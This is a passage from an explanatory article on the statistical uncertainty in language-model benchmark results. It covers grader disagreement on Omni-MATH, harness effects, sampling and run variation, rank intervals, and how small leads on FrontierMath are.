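Averaging R runs divides this variance by R. Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results. Its scores varied about as much across runs with the same set-up as they did across different prompts and sampling settings.

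Run variation is easy to count twice. When each model answers every item once, some items are discordant only because one model happened to answer correctly on that run. Miller's paired standard error uses all the discordant items, so it already includes run variation. Run variation needs a separate entry only if the analyst leaves out sampling error.

### Two graders, two rankings

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems with free-form answers. Its grader, Omni-Judge, is a low-cost language model trained to decide whether an answer means the same as the answer key. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) released a cleaned version, Omni-MATH-2. They edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that needed a picture, asked for a proof or an estimate, or were otherwise unsuitable. Five models then answered the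 remaining 4,181 problems, and Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini each graded the answers.

| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Place under each grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | 1st, 2nd |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 2nd, 3rd |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | 3rd, 1st |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | 4th, 4th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | 5th, 5th |

Kimi leads Gemini by 3.6 points with one grader and trails by 3.1 with the other. The sampling margin on each score is only about one point either way, so an ordinary error bar does not reflect a swing this large. The swing is even larger on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and Kimi 3.9 points higher.

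Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed, to find out which grader was right. In 14 cases, the problem or its answer key was at fault. Among the remaining cases that were settled, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4 per cent of the time, which corresponds to 81 of 84. It usually erred by treating equal expressions as different. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the key was 1/2 + √93/6.

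The 96.4 per cent is a share of the disagreements, not of all verdicts. The graders disagreed on 8 per cent of GPT-5's answers, so Omni-Judge probably misjudged about one answer in 13, plus any that both graders got wrong. GPT-5's score still differs by only 1.1 points between the graders, or about 44 problems, so roughly 191 of the disagreements went one way and 147 the other. Omni-Judge's mistakes nearly cancelled out for GPT-5, but it wrongly rejected far more of Gemini's answers than it wrongly accepted. The reason is unclear, but models may write their final answers in different forms, some of which Omni-Judge handles badly.

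The audit makes GPT-5 mini's ranking more believable, though the mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, not Gemini's or Kimi's. Comparing two graders also can't reveal mistakes that both make. On 28 problems with a missing picture, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

Label error and grader error can also interact. In one problem, the task is to find all pairs of whole numbers with a certain property. The answer key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many. GPT-5 described the whole family. Of the two graders, GPT-5 mini followed the key and marked this answer wrong, while Omni-Judge accepted it through faulty reasoning, so the grader's error cancelled the key's. An analyst who simulates both kinds of error should therefore draw the key first and then a verdict that depends on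 it, instead of adding two separate variances.

A panel of graders may help. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing how AI agents behave, averages the scores that three language models give each response. The panel agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But two of the three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the nine models tested. If a judge is lenient towards its own answers, averaging over three judges only reduces the effect to a third.

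### The software around the model

A model that works as an agent depends on a harness, or scaffold, which is software that presents the task, gives the model tools and carries out its actions. The choice of harness can affect a score more than any other source of error discussed here. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a "Provider Adapter". OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure.

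Both numbers can be right because they come from different systems, so averaging them and reporting 81 plus or minus 19 would be a mistake. The harness is part of what is being measured, so each score needs to be reported with the harness used.

Giving both models the same harness makes a comparison fairer, but the harness can still affect one model more than the other. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching harness changed GPT-5's result by up to 11 per cent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 per cent. A gap of a few points between two such models could therefore depend on which harness the evaluator chose. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, and recommends the leading commercial products for measuring how much a model can do.

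The way an evaluator connects to a model can also affect its score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one. Some companies that host open models cut answers short or returned errors. Both problems lower a score unless the evaluator notices them and repeats the run.

The version of the benchmark can also change a model's rank. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard compiled mainly from Epoch AI's data, ranks GPT-5.5 Pro eleventh with 39.6 per cent. That score dates from April 2026, before the benchmark was corrected, while nearly all the rows around it use the corrected version. Digital Applied lists 78.0 per cent for GPT-5.5 Pro on the corrected version, which would put it level with Gemini 4 in seventh place.

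### Does a fixed list have sampling error?

Whether sampling error belongs in the error budget is disputed. The case against including it is that FrontierMath's private problems are a fixed list, and every model answers all of them. Nobody drew the problems at random from a catalogue of possible problems, and no such catalogue exists. A sampling margin describes how much scores would vary across random draws, so on this view a score on the list has no sampling error. Donner objected to resampling a research group's papers on much the same grounds.

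The case for including sampling error is that hardly anyone cares about the benchmark's particular problems. A reader who takes a higher score to mean that a model is better at mathematics is generalising to other problems, and a different choice of problems could have given a different result.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how much the uncertainty in a ranking depends on what is treated as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, or 570,000 results per model. When they treated every result as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable, even those in the middle with very similar scores. The averages stayed the same when they instead treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, but the intervals overlapped,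 and three models could each be fourth. They conclude that the first analysis applies only to the evaluation set used, which is rarely what readers of a benchmark want.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, also found that leads depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. Oh compared leading models on ten public leaderboards and tested whether the model with the better average led by more than a fifth of the spread in differences between tasks, whether it won on more than 60 per cent of the tasks, and whether more than a fifth of the tasks would have to be removed to reverse its lead. In over half of the comparisons, the model failed at least one test. Failing any one of three tests is easier than failing a particular one, but the tests are lenient. With MMLU's 57 subjects, a lead of a fifth of the spread is only about 1.5 standard errors. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models.

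In the earlier example, A leads B by eight items on a 500-item benchmark. Label error alone gave that gap a standard deviation of 4.0 items, and including sampling error raised it to 5.8. If two runs of the same model also disagree on 12 items, that adds a variance of 6 for each model.

| What the analyst has | 95% margin, fixed list | 95% margin, wider ability |
|---|---|---|
| One run per model, keys not fully checked | ±2.1 points | ±2.3 points |
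| Many runs, every key checked | 0 | ±1.8 points |

Checking the answer keys and repeating runs can remove all the uncertainty about a model's score on a fixed list of questions, but not about its wider ability. The dispute over which of these a benchmark should measure therefore matters a great deal once that work is done, and hardly matters with one run and doubtful keys.

Each side is right about a different claim. We need a sampling error to say that Astra is better at mathematics, but not to say that it solved more of these 285 problems. Benchmark makers seldom choose items at random, so the usual sampling margin is probably too narrow for the wider claim, but that doesn't justify setting it to zero.

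### Intervals for ranks

A leaderboard can also show the uncertainty in each model's rank. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, test each model against every other. If b models are significantly better than a given model, its best possible rank is b + 1. If w of the M models are significantly worse, its worst possible rank is M − w. Each model that the test can't distinguish from it widens this range by one place.

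When a model is compared with dozens of others, some differences will look significant by chance. The method therefore uses Holm's correction, which sets the strictest standard for the clearest difference and relaxes it step by step for the rest. Among 45 models, the clearest difference must be at least about 3.3 standard errors to count as significant, instead of the usual two.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied this to 45 models from Arena, where people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. The data are from 2025, so the models are no longer current. These were the top ten:

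| Place | Model | Score | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1126 | 1 |
| 2 | o3 | 1083 | 2–7 |
| 3 | ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 1081 | 2–7 |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (May preview) | 1078 | 2–8 |
| 5 | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 1077 | 2–8 |
| 6 | Grok 3 preview | 1074 | 2–8 |
| 7 | Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1070 | 2–8 |
| 8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1064 | 4–8 |
| 9 | Qwen3 235B, without thinking | 1044 | 9–11 |
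| 10 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (April preview) | 1037 | 9–18 |

Only the leader's place is certain. Further down, some intervals cover 14 places. Arena's own published rank ranges match these intervals for about half of the models and are narrower for the others.

The same work shows that an obvious way to simulate ranks can be unreliable. The method is to resample the results many times, sort the models each time and keep the middle 95 per cent of each model's ranks. In simulations with tied models, these intervals covered the true ranks only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the pairwise tests. If two models are equal, either could be first, but the resampled results tend to favour whichever happened to score higher. Monte Carlo draws of answer keys could fail in the same way, so it is safer to simulate the gap between each pair of models and build the rank intervals from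 those gaps.

None of these intervals includes label error. The method assumes that each observed score is "an unbiased but noisy estimate" of the true one, but wrong answer keys bias the scores. In the MMLU data, an answer that matches a wrong key counts as correct in all 100 wordings of the prompt. Arena has no answer keys, but its voters can prefer the worse answer, for example because it is longer. More votes would make the ranking look more certain without correcting this error.

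Label error may nevertheless have affected the MMLU intervals. Nearly all the models were statistically tied in virology, and *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* suggests leaving out subjects that separate models poorly. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they examined. If all of those errors were answer keys that were wrong at random, gaps between models on four-option questions would shrink to about a quarter of their true size. The models may therefore be tied because of wrong keys, not because they know equally much about viruses.

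Neuhof and Benjamini also describe a test that could allow for label error, though they propose it for another purpose. It checks whether a gap is larger than some margin δ, rather than larger than zero, where a difference below δ (2 points, for example) has no practical importance. An analyst could set δ to the largest bias that is plausible given an audit. Two models would then count as different only if their gap exceeded that bias by more than the random error.

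### A lead of seven problems on FrontierMath

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.7 per cent on FrontierMath's corrected Tiers 1–3 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2, according to secondary sources. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes 295 problems, ten of them public, and bases its scores on the other 285. Solving 267 and 260 of these gives scores that round to the two reported percentages, so Astra's lead is seven problems, or 2.5 points.

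Astra missed 18 problems and Opus missed 25, so the number of discordant problems can range from 7, if Opus solved nothing that Astra missed, to 43, if they missed no problem in common. The last column gives the chance that fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the discordant problems did.

| Discordant problems (Astra wins – Opus wins) | 95% margin, sampling error including run variation | Chance of such a split by luck |
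|---|---|---|
| 7 (7 – 0) | ±1.8 points | 2% |
| 9 (8 – 1) | ±2.0 points | 4% |
| 11 (9 – 2) | ±2.3 points | 7% |
| 21 (14 – 7) | ±3.1 points | 19% |
| 43 (25 – 18) | ±4.5 points | 36% |

The lead is significant by the exact test only if there are nine or fewer discordant problems. Wang's rule of thumb for the paired standard error suggests there are between 17 and 23. On that basis, the lead is too small to show that Astra is better on problems of this kind.

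Four label errors could reverse Astra's lead. If Astra had matched a wrong key on four problems and Opus had answered each correctly, correcting the keys would move the gap by eight and put Opus one ahead. Four problems are 1.4 per cent of the set, and Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42 per cent of the whole benchmark four months earlier.

That worst case is unlikely. Lucky matches are very rare on FrontierMath, so to match a wrong key Astra would have to make the same mistake as the problem's writer or have seen the key. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to the solutions of 237 of the 290 old problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI compared how an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, did on problems that OpenAI could and couldn't see. On Tiers 1–3 it solved 52 per cent of the visible problems and 42 per cent of the held-out ones, but on Tier 4 it solved 25 per cent of the visible problems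 and 55 per cent of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results aren't clear evidence that the model had memorised keys, though they don't rule it out.

If neither model matched a wrong key, the remaining errors can affect the gap only on problems that both models missed. With 21 discordant problems, there are 11 of those. Suppose, pessimistically, that half of their keys are wrong and that in 80 per cent of those cases exactly one of the models is right, equally often Astra and Opus. Suppose too that both models are about as erratic between runs as GPT-5 Pro was, after allowing for their much higher scores. The budget is then:

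| Entry | Standard deviation | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | 2.1 problems | ±1.4 points |
| Variation between runs | 3.9 problems | ±2.7 points |
| Sampling error, including variation between runs | 4.6 problems | ±3.1 points |
| Total for these 285 problems (label error and runs) | 4.4 problems | ±3.0 points |
| Total for problems of this kind (label and sampling error) | 5.0 problems | ±3.5 points |

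The 2.5-point gap is smaller than either total. If nothing else favours either model, the probability that Astra is ahead is still a little above 90 per cent in both cases. Label error contributes least here, and the comparison would remain uncertain even with perfect answer keys. Repeated runs would help most with the narrower claim about these 285 problems. The entry for runs is also the least certain, because it is based on the four problems on which GPT-5 Pro's runs disagreed. The budget leaves out test settings, which could increase the totals.

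### Tier 4, where one problem is worth 2.4 points

On Tier 4, Epoch AI scores models on 41 private problems. LLM Reference lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100 per cent, GPT-6 Astra at 97.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 95.0. Astra missed one problem, and Opus's score fits 38 of 40, so one of its answers presumably went unscored. The 2.6-point gap between Astra and Opus is one or two problems. So few problems were solved by only one of the two models that the difference could not be statistically significant, however those problems were split.

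These scores also favour models that Epoch AI tested in several configurations, because LLM Reference lists only the best result for each model. If three configurations are equally good and each has GPT-5 Pro's run-to-run variation of 1.4 problems, the best of their three scores will be too high by 1.2 problems on average. That bias alone is about 3 points, which is more than the gap between Astra and Opus.

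Wrong answer keys are probably no longer a serious problem on Tier 4. GPT-6.1 Sol matched all 41 keys, which would be unlikely if several were wrong. Memorisation could explain some matches, because OpenAI had access to the solutions of 28 of the 48 problems in the old version, but Epoch AI had held back the other 20.

A lead on Tier 4 needs at least six discordant problems, all in the leader's favour, to be significant at the 95 per cent level. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and about 75 per cent for GPT-5.5, with both models on the same harness at maximum effort. That lead amounts to five or six problems, so even a 13-point gap is at best borderline significant.

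Because GPT-6.1 Sol has a perfect score, every problem that a rival missed is discordant, so its rank interval can be calculated from the published totals. Fable 5.1 missed five problems, too few for a significant difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 missed eight and Gemini 4 missed nine, and both are significantly worse even after Holm's correction, as are all the models below them. Without GPT-5.5 Pro's score from the old version, GPT-6.1 Sol's interval runs from first to fifth place.
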